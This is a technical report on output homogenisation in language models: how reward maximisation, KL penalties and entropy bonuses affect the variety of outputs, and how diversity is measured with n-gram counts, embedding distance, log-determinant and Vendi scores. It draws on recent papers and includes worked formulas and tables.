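# Do explicit diversity objectives keep optimised AI systems from producing the same outputs?

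## What output homogenisation is and what a diversity term is meant to do

Output homogenisation occurs when an AI system's outputs narrow to a few similar ones even though many good ones exist. It is most visible in language models, the systems behind chatbots, after developers have trained them to give answers that people or automatic checks score highly. One proposed remedy is a diversity term, an extra part of the training objective that raises the score when outputs differ. Reinforcement-learning researchers were already adding such terms to other systems in the 2010s.

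The request "Write a story" has many good answers. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five wordings of this request to four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, 1,000 times per wording for each model, and collected 20,000 stories. A lighthouse appears in 51% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. About 88% contain at least one of eleven words, such as Mara, clockmaker and librarian. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

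Human writing does not explain this, since the name Elias is about 900 times more frequent in the generated stories than in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno found the eleven words in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories it was trained on after its initial training on web text. The share rose from 3% in the first stage of that later training to 11% in the last. They suspect that efforts to keep out copyrighted characters and adult content favour such harmless material, but they leave testing this to future work.

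### Three kinds of sameness

The lighthouse stories come from individual models repeating themselves on effectively the same prompt. Models also repeat themselves when the answer is a single number. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

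A model's answers to unrelated prompts can also share a style or structure. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this separately from repetition on a single prompt. To measure per-input diversity, they drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, scored the variety within each set of 16, and averaged the scores. To measure across-input diversity, they took one output per input and scored the variety of the resulting set.

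Between-model homogeneity is similarity among the outputs of separately trained models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including releases from the autumn of 2026, to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". The prompt "Pick a word" allows any English word, yet 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with lists produced by people, the models' answers were more concentrated than the people's. The Artificial Hivemind study, covered in a later section, reports a similar convergence in longer answers. Users' own work can also become more similar if they all take suggestions from the same model.

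A diversity term normally compares outputs of the model being trained, usually its outputs for a single prompt. It therefore acts directly on repetition and only indirectly, if at all, on the other two kinds of sameness. For example, a model could name a different tree on every call and still draw on the same short list as other models.

### The training objective

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution that training can change. The reward is a score for each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. For mathematics or code, the reward can instead come from a program that checks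 the answer. The reference model is a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning began.

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs that a model can produce. Lighthouse stories form one mode, and stories about a detective in a rainy city might form another. Mode collapse is the loss of most modes, which leaves nearly all the probability on one or a few. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, traces the term "mode collapse" to an earlier class of image generators and notes that writers on language models use it loosely.

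The word "loss" can overstate the change, since a mode may remain at a very low probability. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and found novel poems among the repetitive ones, without prompting for variety. If that holds generally, diversity is easier to increase, because a diversity term only needs to move probability towards outputs the model can already produce.

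The objectives in this report mostly have the following form, or a close relative of it:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] + α · D(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, x a prompt, y the policy's output, r the reward, and E an average over prompts and outputs. Training changes π to maximise J.

Maximising the expected reward, E[ r(x, y) ], moves probability towards high-scoring outputs, regardless of how varied they are. Suppose a model can write four stories, and each earns 0.90. A policy that always writes the same story averages 0.90, and so does one that writes each story a quarter of the time. If one story earns 0.91 instead, the policy that always writes it has the highest average.

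The diversity term, D(π), measures how much the outputs to the same prompt differ, and α sets its weight. Many versions rely on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an output, so that similar outputs lie close together. D can then be the average distance between the embeddings of every pair in a sample of outputs. In the example, let D be 0 for the policy that repeats its best story and 0.5 for the even mixture. With α at 0.1 and no KL penalty, the mixture scores 0.9025 + 0.05, or 0.9525, which is higher than the 0.91 for repetition. With α at 0.01, the mixture scores only 0.9075, so repetition scores higher. The outcome depends on the size of the reward gap relative to α, which somebody has to choose. Because diversity is a property of a set of outputs, training also has to score several outputs together, which makes D a group reward.

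The KL penalty, weighted by β, penalises the policy for moving its distribution away from the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy puts much more probability on some outputs than the reference model did. Developers use it mainly to stop the policy from drifting into odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β lowered per-input diversity as well as reward. The drop in reward was expected, but the drop in diversity is surprising because the reference model is usually the more varied of the two, so staying close to it would seem to preserve variety. The next section derives the exact distribution that maximises the objective and discusses why the penalty does not reliably preserve variety.

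Ordinary training from human feedback sets α to zero. Optimising the objective then roughly means concentrating on the highest-scoring output, which may be what developers want in a system that has to choose one action. Anyone who values variety for its own sake has a reason to write it into the objective.

### When sameness is a fault

A model asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country should give the same answer every time, but when it is asked for any Spanish-speaking country, repeating one answer hides the other correct ones. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into eight types and defines which differences between answers count for each. If the prompt asks for the number of divisors of 196, the answer should stay the same, but the method of finding it can vary. For a riddle or a story, differences in tone,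 plot or setting count, but new wording for the same plot does not. For advice, differences in viewpoint count. The paper calls differences that a user would find meaningful "functional diversity". It also warns that rewarding a model for varying its answers to factual questions can lead it to misreport history.

Even within one type of task, somebody has to decide which differences matter. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, and illustrates this with love stories about a nurse written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship. A set of such stories could vary widely in plot and setting, and score well on embedding distance, without changing that default.

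A narrow default would do less harm if users could ask for something else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this works. They trained models to favour one side of everyday decisions on which cultures differ, for instance individual choice over the interests of the group, and then instructed the models to answer from the other side. Before this training, the models followed either instruction well. As training continued, they followed the instruction for the untrained side less and less often, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed it. Extra training on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixture of aims behind a commercial chatbot, but the result limits the hopeful reading of the poems, because it shows that enough training pressure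 can make a model less able to give an alternative when asked, as well as less likely to offer one unprompted.

### How much variety each training stage removes

Kirk and colleagues provided early controlled evidence that training on human feedback reduces variety. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to imitate reference summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a second version further on human preferences. The second version's outputs for the same input were much less diverse, both in their word sequences and in their embeddings, while diversity across inputs fell only slightly. They found no meaningful difference on a third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, or in initial trials on general instructions, where answers are longer. The evidence is therefore strong for short summaries but weaker for other kinds of output.

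It also left open which stage of modern training reduces diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras examined 13 saved versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release both its data and its intermediate stages. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and contested questions. They measured diversity using word sequences, embedding distance, contradiction, and the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct outputs in a set.

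Olmo 3 comes in three lines. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both are trained in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference training directly on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

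| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in the Think line came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was used. Karouzos and colleagues suggest the data is the reason, because only two other models had written the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. That is plausible, but the two lines are hard to compare because the Instruct line started from the Think model after its supervised stage. The −38 in the Instruct row therefore represents a rise from 38% of the base model's variety to 62%. Parikh's census likewise shows that, in three open training processes, supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step towards the answers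 that all models share.

By the Vendi Score, the number of distinct outputs among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Part of that drop is an improvement. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in embedding distance remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs, so nearly all the lost variety was among incorrect ones. The same filter left 83% of the loss on a test of following formatting instructions and around 60% on mathematics. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

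Less variety among correct answers can also reduce the benefit of taking a majority vote over repeated attempts. Two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. A majority vote over 16 attempts added 15 percentage points for the model with twice the variety among its correct answers, and 7 for the other.

Karouzos and colleagues also suppressed the Think models' written reasoning and concluded that this recovers no variety. Their per-task figures support that conclusion on most tasks but not on summaries, where embedding distance roughly doubled in the final model and quality fell heavily on at least one of the three summary sets.

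The stage at which a diversity term is added therefore matters. If it were added during reinforcement learning, training would start from a model that has already lost much of its variety, and a KL penalty would keep the policy close to that model.

### Three tests for a diversity term

To test whether a diversity term raises measured diversity, a model trained with the term has to be compared with one trained the same way without it. The two models also have to be of similar quality, because the RL-Zero models show that a model can stay varied simply by remaining worse at the task.

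A diversity measure may not capture the differences that matter to people. On story prompts, the Think models' variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A term that rewarded new word sequences would have scored this change as an improvement. Embedding distance is a better guide, though an imperfect one. Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge 105 pairs of answers, and embedding distance tracked those judgements more closely than vocabulary did, but less closely than a language model that had been told which differences count for the task.

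In the experiments of Dierking and colleagues, stronger optimisation, through either more training steps or a weaker KL penalty, made the favoured side more dominant and the other side harder to reach. Those runs used no diversity term, so they show only the pressure that such a term would have to withstand. A strong optimiser would also raise D through whichever change in the outputs reduces reward least, whether or not a reader would call the result more varied.

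## Why maximising a reward narrows outputs, and what entropy and KL terms change

When the training objective has no diversity term, a known formula gives the target distribution, which is the distribution that would maximise the objective exactly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to check whether the target is varied. With common settings, the target is often narrow, and in those cases more computing power or a better training algorithm only brings the policy closer to that narrow distribution.

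### The target distribution under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, and with α set to zero, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The reward r(y) equals β · log exp( r(y)/β ), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ] )

The expression in square brackets does not sum to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper distribution:

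π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The objective is then −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z. Training cannot change Z, and the KL term is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π* itself. It takes each output's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by exp(reward/β). In a comparison of two outputs, Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β )

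Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two stories, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as a commonly used value, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring story are exp(100), or about 10^43 to 1. The gap was only 0.01 in the earlier example, where one story scored 0.91 and three others scored 0.90. If the reference model is equally likely to write all four, a β of 0.001 still gives the best story 99.99% of the probability. At 0.01 it gets 48%, and at 0.1 it gets 27%, close to the 25% of an even split.

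A large β therefore preserves variety among good outputs, but it also preserves bad outputs. At a β of 0.1, a story that scores 0.50 is only about 55 times less likely than one that scores 0.90, if both were equally likely under the reference model. If the reference model writes a hundred such stories for every good one, most of the trained model's stories will still be bad. GX-Chen and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. A small β put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring output, while a large β spread it over more of the good outputs but also left more on the poor ones.

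Rewards from an automatic check behave differently, because every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, by geometry 0.6% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Training can remove the wrong answers, but algebra will still be 100 times more common than geometry, whatever the value of β. This kind of reinforcement learning neither creates nor repairs the imbalance between correct methods, which matters for a model like Olmo 3 Think that had lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning began.

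Reward models trained on human ratings rarely score two outputs exactly alike, so reward and reference probability usually both affect which output the target favours. If raters also prefer familiar text, a bias discussed in a later section, both factors favour familiar outputs. When the less familiar output earns the higher reward, β determines which output is more likely. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model favours an output worth 0.75 over one worth 1.0 by about 6.7 to 1. The two are equally likely in the target when β is about 0.13, and the higher-reward output is more likely only below that value. GX-Chen and colleagues base a remedy called MARA, also discussed later, on this condition for equal probability.

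Once β passes the balance point, raising it further makes the target less even, which may help explain why Kirk and colleagues found less variety with a larger β. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a very large β returns the policy to the more varied reference model.

### Reversing the KL penalty

A KL penalty can average over either of the two distributions it compares. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own outputs. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs, so it penalises the policy heavily for dropping anything the reference model often produces. Forward KL therefore has a reputation for covering every mode, and some researchers have adopted it to try to preserve variety.

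Its target distribution has a different form:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

Here Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two outputs earn the same reward, their denominators are equal. As under reverse KL, their relative odds therefore stay the same as in the reference model, and geometry is still 100 times rarer than algebra.

When rewards are unequal, forward KL favours the higher-reward output far less strongly. For two equally familiar outputs with a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, the odds are about 200 to 1 instead of 10^43 to 1. That difference would matter to a system that draws thousands of attempts, but a user who asks for a few stories would almost certainly see the same one either way, because the higher-reward output still has 99.5% of the probability under forward KL.

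The reputations of reverse and forward KL come from a different problem, fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a fixed target with several peaks. A bell curve cannot match all the peaks, so it settles on one under reverse KL and stretches across several under forward KL. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks with either KL. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that maximising a reward with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimising a forward KL towards any fixed distribution.

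### How a small lead grows during training

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The prompt asked for a random choice between 1 and 2, and either number earned a reward of 1.0 if correctly formatted. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

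The target distribution does not fully account for this result. It keeps the reference model's odds between the two numbers, so some 2s should remain unless the reference model hardly ever produced them. The path that training takes may explain the result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses this path in a simplified setting, where a policy chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome i has an adjustable score, and its probability p_i is proportional to the exponential of that score. Training raises the average reward by small, continuous steps, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

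Let a_i be the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The score of outcome i then changes at the rate p_i · a_i, and the odds between two outcomes follow

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

The factor p_i appears because an outcome affects training only when the policy samples it, so its probability multiplies its update. Suppose a model uses one correct method with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.3, and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.2. Correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each correct method has an advantage of 0.2. The score of the more common method rises at a rate of 0.10 and that of the rarer method at 0.06, so the gap between them widens even though both receive the same reward.

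Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward in training always leads to collapse, even among equally good outcomes. Their equation does not support so strong a claim. If every outcome earns the same reward, each earns exactly the average, so every advantage is zero and the probabilities do not change, however uneven they are.

When there is a worse outcome, as in the example, the advantage of a correct method equals the probability of a wrong answer, so the drift weakens as the model makes fewer mistakes. With the starting values above, the odds between the two methods widen from 1.7 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1 while wrong answers fall from 20% to 1%. The odds would keep widening as training continued, but as a power of training time and not exponentially, as the paper states. The claim of inevitable collapse holds when one outcome earns more than all the others and nothing opposes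 the reward.

A real run is also noisier than the equation. The policy draws a limited sample at each step, so one correct answer can get ahead early by chance. The feedback then enlarges its lead for as long as wrong answers remain. The training algorithm can also affect variety. Many language-model developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Like related algorithms, it clips updates, limiting how far one step can change an answer's probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that clipping the updates from above-average answers narrows the distribution, while clipping those from below-average answers widens it. Two runs with the same reward and the same β can therefore end with different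 amounts of variety.

### What an entropy bonus does to the target

The entropy of a distribution measures how evenly it spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y)

It is zero when one output is certain and largest when all outputs are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds η · H(π) to the objective, with η as its weight, and is the simplest kind of diversity term. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the target distribution for a reward with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus:

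π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^( β/(β+η) ) · exp( r(y) / (β+η) )

The entropy bonus flattens the reference model's preferences and also weakens the effect of the reward. If η equals β, the exponent is one half, and the odds between the two correct methods fall from 100 to 1 in the reference model to 10 to 1. Without a KL penalty, the bonus makes all outputs that earn the same reward equally likely.

This result conflicts with a remark by Sinha and colleagues that their equation holds whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty is used, "as long as the objective remains expected return". Adding an entropy bonus changes the objective, so that condition no longer holds. Their proof covers only expected reward, so it does not support the abstract's claim that collapse is inevitable regardless of entropy regularisation. In their closing discussion, they are more careful and describe such terms as opposing the pressure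 towards collapse and softening its effects.

When rewards differ, the entropy and KL terms can fairly be described as softening the preference for the higher-reward answer. With their weights, β and η, both at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 still produces odds of exp(50), or about 5 × 10^21 to 1. Reducing those odds to 10 to 1 would require weights that add up to about 0.043. An answer whose reward is 0.5 lower than a good one's would then be only 100,000 times less likely. That is weak protection against bad answers, because a language model can write vastly more of them than good ones.

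Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, present the same two terms as protection against mode collapse. They train a generator to insert errors into correct mathematical reasoning and a reward model to catch them, applying a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both. At the optimum, these terms guarantee that every output the initial model could write keeps a probability above zero, but a policy that favours one output by odds of 10^43 to 1 also meets that condition. The paper also argues that the terms give the game a single equilibrium and make training converge on it, but the generator's outputs at that equilibrium can still be narrow. The game separately discourages repetition, because the reward model can learn to catch any error the generator uses too often.

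An entropy bonus may also spread probability over the wrong things. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which a policy moves step by step to one of two end points, A and B, which have equal rewards. Thirty-five paths lead to A and seven lead to B. They trained the policy using GRPO with an entropy bonus. It found both end points early in training, but by the end of training nearly all its paths led to A.

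A policy that chose each of the 42 paths equally often would still reach A 83% of the time, because more paths lead there. The trained policy reached A even more often, so the bonus did not keep the paths equally likely either. Sinha and colleagues respond with inverse probability scaling, a change to the reward that a later section describes. Language has a similar problem, because some ideas can be worded in many more ways than others.

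### Entropy over next words

Nobody can list every text that a language model might write, so developers usually calculate entropy one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The bonus rewards the entropy of that distribution, averaged over all positions in the answer.

A word-level entropy bonus does not distinguish a choice between ideas from a choice between synonyms. Suppose that at ten points in a story the model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms. The story then has 1,024 versions and 10 bits of entropy, where one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. An even choice among four plots adds only 2 bits. If one plot gets a slightly higher reward, the model can use that plot every time and replace the lost 2 bits by varying two more pairs of synonyms, so entropy stays the same even though every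 story has the same plot.

The bonus can still affect ideas, since some words commit the answer to a direction. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), which analysed a 7-billion-parameter model as it learned mathematics, reports that learning concentrated on a small set of uncertain words where the reasoning could fork. It also found that updates had the most effect on words tied to formal reasoning. But many uncertain words are not forks, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that encouraging exploration at every uncertain word dilutes the training signal with trivial choices of wording.

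Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a more selective entropy bonus in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They averaged entropy over the words of each answer, because total entropy grows with length and would reward long answers. They also applied the bonus only to correct answers, because in wrong answers it would make unlikely words more likely for no good reason. The bonus raises the probability of any word below about 37%, which includes most of the vocabulary at any position.

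The paper used the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. One version used GRPO alone and the other added the bonus with a weight of 0.01. The bonus raised average first-attempt accuracy on four sets of problems from 62.2% to 64.4%. This is a gain of 2.2 percentage points, which the paper headlines as a relative improvement of 3.5%. The average fell to 63.2% when the bonus also applied to wrong answers. Larger weights lowered it too. A weight of 0.02 gave 62.8%, and 0.05 gave 61.7%, which is slightly worse than using no bonus. On a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, the bonus raised the average from 56.1% to 57.4%.

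Yao and colleagues measured variety by sampling five answers to each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The table compares the model before reinforcement learning with the two trained versions. The first row gives accuracy, and in the other rows higher numbers mean more variety.

| Measure on GSM8K | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at first attempt (%) | 57.6 | 88.7 | 91.7 |
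| Distinct equations across answers | 92.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Difference in word sequences between answers | 86.0 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| Distinct word sequences within an answer | 29.3 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

The bonus raised both accuracy and variety, but it recovered only about a quarter of the loss in distinct equations and a tenth of the loss in word-sequence differences between answers. The wording within each answer became slightly more varied than before training. One would expect this pattern from a bonus that acts on the choice of each next word. The comparison with the untrained model exaggerates the loss, since that model got more than 40% of the questions wrong and some of its variety must have been among the mistakes.

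Different equations are a better sign of different methods than different wording is, though two answers can use different equations within the same method. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus captures statistical variation, whereas a user may want, for example, one algebraic and one arithmetic solution to the same problem. Meeting that request would require an explicit definition of the difference.

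A comparison of 12 models on a set of competition problems motivated their bonus. They took the problems each model failed at the first attempt and measured how many it could solve within 16 tries. Among models that solved more than 40% of the problems at the first attempt, those with more varied equations recovered more of their failures, a strong relationship (R² = 0.81). They found no such relationship among weaker models. The result is partly due to the measure itself, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer 16 times cannot recover from it. The comparison does not show that adding variety to a given model would make it better at reasoning.

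### Entropy as a resource in reasoning training

Whereas Yao and colleagues compared models at the end of training, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy during training. They trained eleven open models from four families using three algorithms, without a KL penalty. Next-word entropy fell almost immediately and kept falling towards zero as scores rose. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy dropped by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in score.

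A simple curve fitted the relationship between the score R and the entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the runs. When the entropy H reaches zero, the score is b − a, which the curve implies is the maximum the model can reach. Cui and colleagues therefore describe training as exchanging entropy for reward. But the curve describes runs in which nothing kept entropy from falling, so by itself it cannot show that preserving entropy would raise the maximum score.

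Their explanation for the fall in entropy resembles Sinha and colleagues' equation. *LightReasoner* (2025) restates it as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the words with a high advantage are already likely, the update makes them even more likely and entropy falls. If they are mostly unlikely words, entropy can rise. A pretrained model usually assigns high probability to the right words as well as the common ones, which would explain why entropy falls so quickly.

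Cui and colleagues therefore intervene only on words where this covariance is high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two versions of their method. Clip-Cov sets the update to zero for a small share of those words, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The method's documentation page in verl, an open-source training library, reports average improvements over GRPO on reasoning tests of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. These results show that slowing the loss of entropy can help a model find correct answers, but they don't show that its correct answers use more varied methods.

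Some of the entropy lost in training was undesirable. In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, badly formatted answers, garbled or repetitive text, and answers that mixed languages became much less common as entropy fell. An entropy bonus on all next words would reward some of those faults.

An entropy bonus can also make training unstable. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, GRPO with an entropy bonus kept entropy high throughout and ended in what the paper calls an entropy explosion. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that a similar bonus raised entropy at first, then caused a sudden spike after step 1,500. One response is to adjust the bonus's weight during training. *Revisiting Entropy* tested this as a way to keep entropy above a chosen floor, in one case the model's entropy before training. This removes the need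 to guess a fixed weight, but someone still has to choose the floor.

Later comparisons give little reason to treat high entropy as a goal. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested several methods on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that no ranking held across both sizes and all measures. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of a set of 500 mathematics problems. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers ran up to the length limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, favours Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus but also reports that it does not prevent every collapse. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up while accuracy swung back and forth.

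Differences in variety may show up only when a model gets many attempts. Among the larger models in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the DAPO method did best when each model gave only its most likely answer, with 77.2% correct. Given 64 attempts per problem, DAPO solved 92.6%, KL-Cov 94.0%, and another method, EP-GRPO, 94.8%. Even these rankings did not follow the order of the models' entropy.

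## How output diversity is measured

Calculating entropy requires the probabilities a model assigns, but most other diversity measures need only a sample of its outputs to the same prompt. They may compare those outputs by their words, embeddings, judged meaning, or success at a task. If a developer uses one of these measures as the diversity term D, the objective will also miss any differences that the measure fails to detect.

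### Counting words

The simplest measure, distinct-n, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the set) / (total number of n-grams in the set)

The sentences "The fire was put out" and "Firefighters extinguished the blaze" report the same event but get high diversity scores. Together they have eight distinct words out of nine, so distinct-1 is 0.89. All seven two-word sequences are distinct, so distinct-2 is 1.0, the highest possible score.

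Self-BLEU measures overlap. BLEU is a machine-translation score that compares a sentence with one or more reference translations. It takes the share of the sentence's n-grams that also occur in the references, for n from 1 to 4, combines the four shares in a geometric mean, and applies a penalty if the sentence is too short. Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references:

self-BLEU = (1/k) · Σ BLEU( yᵢ, the other k − 1 outputs )

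A high score means that the k outputs repeat one another's phrases. Like distinct-n, self-BLEU treats a thorough paraphrase as a new answer.

Length also distorts word counts, because longer texts reuse more common words. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) added up the distinct-n scores for n from 1 to 4, so the maximum was 4. News articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while human-written summaries averaging 52 words scored 3.16. They also measured self-BLEU and compression ratio, which is a text's original size divided by its compressed size and is higher for repetitive text. When they cut all summaries to the same length, both measures showed less diversity in model-written summaries than in human ones.

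Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting compression, self-BLEU and a count of repeated four-word phrases, always together with text length. They favoured scores that separate model-written from human-written summaries, which assumes that the human ones are more varied. They collected no human ratings of diversity. Each summary came from a different article, so the results concern diversity across inputs and provide little evidence about repeated answers to one prompt.

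### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings can reveal that two differently worded sentences have similar meanings. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The most common measure averages the cosine distance over all pairs of answers:

mean distance = [ 2 / (k(k − 1)) ] · Σ ( 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) )

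Here eᵢ is the embedding of answer i, and the sum covers each pair once. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) divides this value by two so that it lies between 0 and 1, which leaves rankings unchanged.

Two other measures start from the similarity matrix L, which lists the cosine between the embeddings of every pair of answers. If all embeddings have length 1, the determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape they span. For two answers with cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c², so orthogonal answers score 1, answers with a cosine of 0.9 score 0.19, and identical answers score 0.

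A single pair of identical answers makes the whole determinant zero, however varied the other answers are. Its logarithm is then minus infinity, which makes it unusable as a reward. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, avoid this by using

log det( L + I )

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For k embeddings of length 1, the score ranges from log(1 + k) if all are identical to k · log 2 if all are orthogonal.

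The Vendi Score turns L into an effective number of distinct answers. It divides L by k and uses the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₖ of the result. Each eigenvalue gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction, and the shares add up to 1:

Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ )

The sum is the entropy of these shares. If a set spreads evenly over m directions, its Vendi Score is m.

### Ten answers, three scores

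The three embedding measures can rank the same sets differently. The table gives each measure's scores for four sets of ten answers, using embeddings of length 1 and natural logarithms.

| Ten answers | Mean distance | Vendi Score | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orthogonal to one another | 1.00 | 10 | 6.93 |
| Two orthogonal groups of five copies | 0.56 | 2 | 3.58 |
| Two opposed groups of five copies | 1.11 | 1 | 2.40 |
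| Ten copies of one answer | 0.00 | 1 | 2.40 |

Mean distance ranks two equal, opposed groups of answers above ten entirely different answers. This is because the formula equals (k² − |s|²) / (k(k − 1)), where k is the number of answers and s is the sum of their embeddings. For a given k, the measure therefore depends only on how far the embeddings cancel out, and those of two equal, opposed groups cancel completely.

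The other two measures have a different flaw. They treat opposite embeddings as lying along a single direction, so the opposed groups score the same as ten copies of one answer, even though a person would probably count two answers.

Text embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, and even unrelated texts often have a positive cosine. If no cosine is negative, mean distance cannot exceed 1, and ten orthogonal answers reach that maximum. Positive cosines also lower the Vendi Score. Ten different stories whose embeddings all have a pairwise cosine of 0.7 score only 3.2. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models under the same embedding than as a literal count of ideas.

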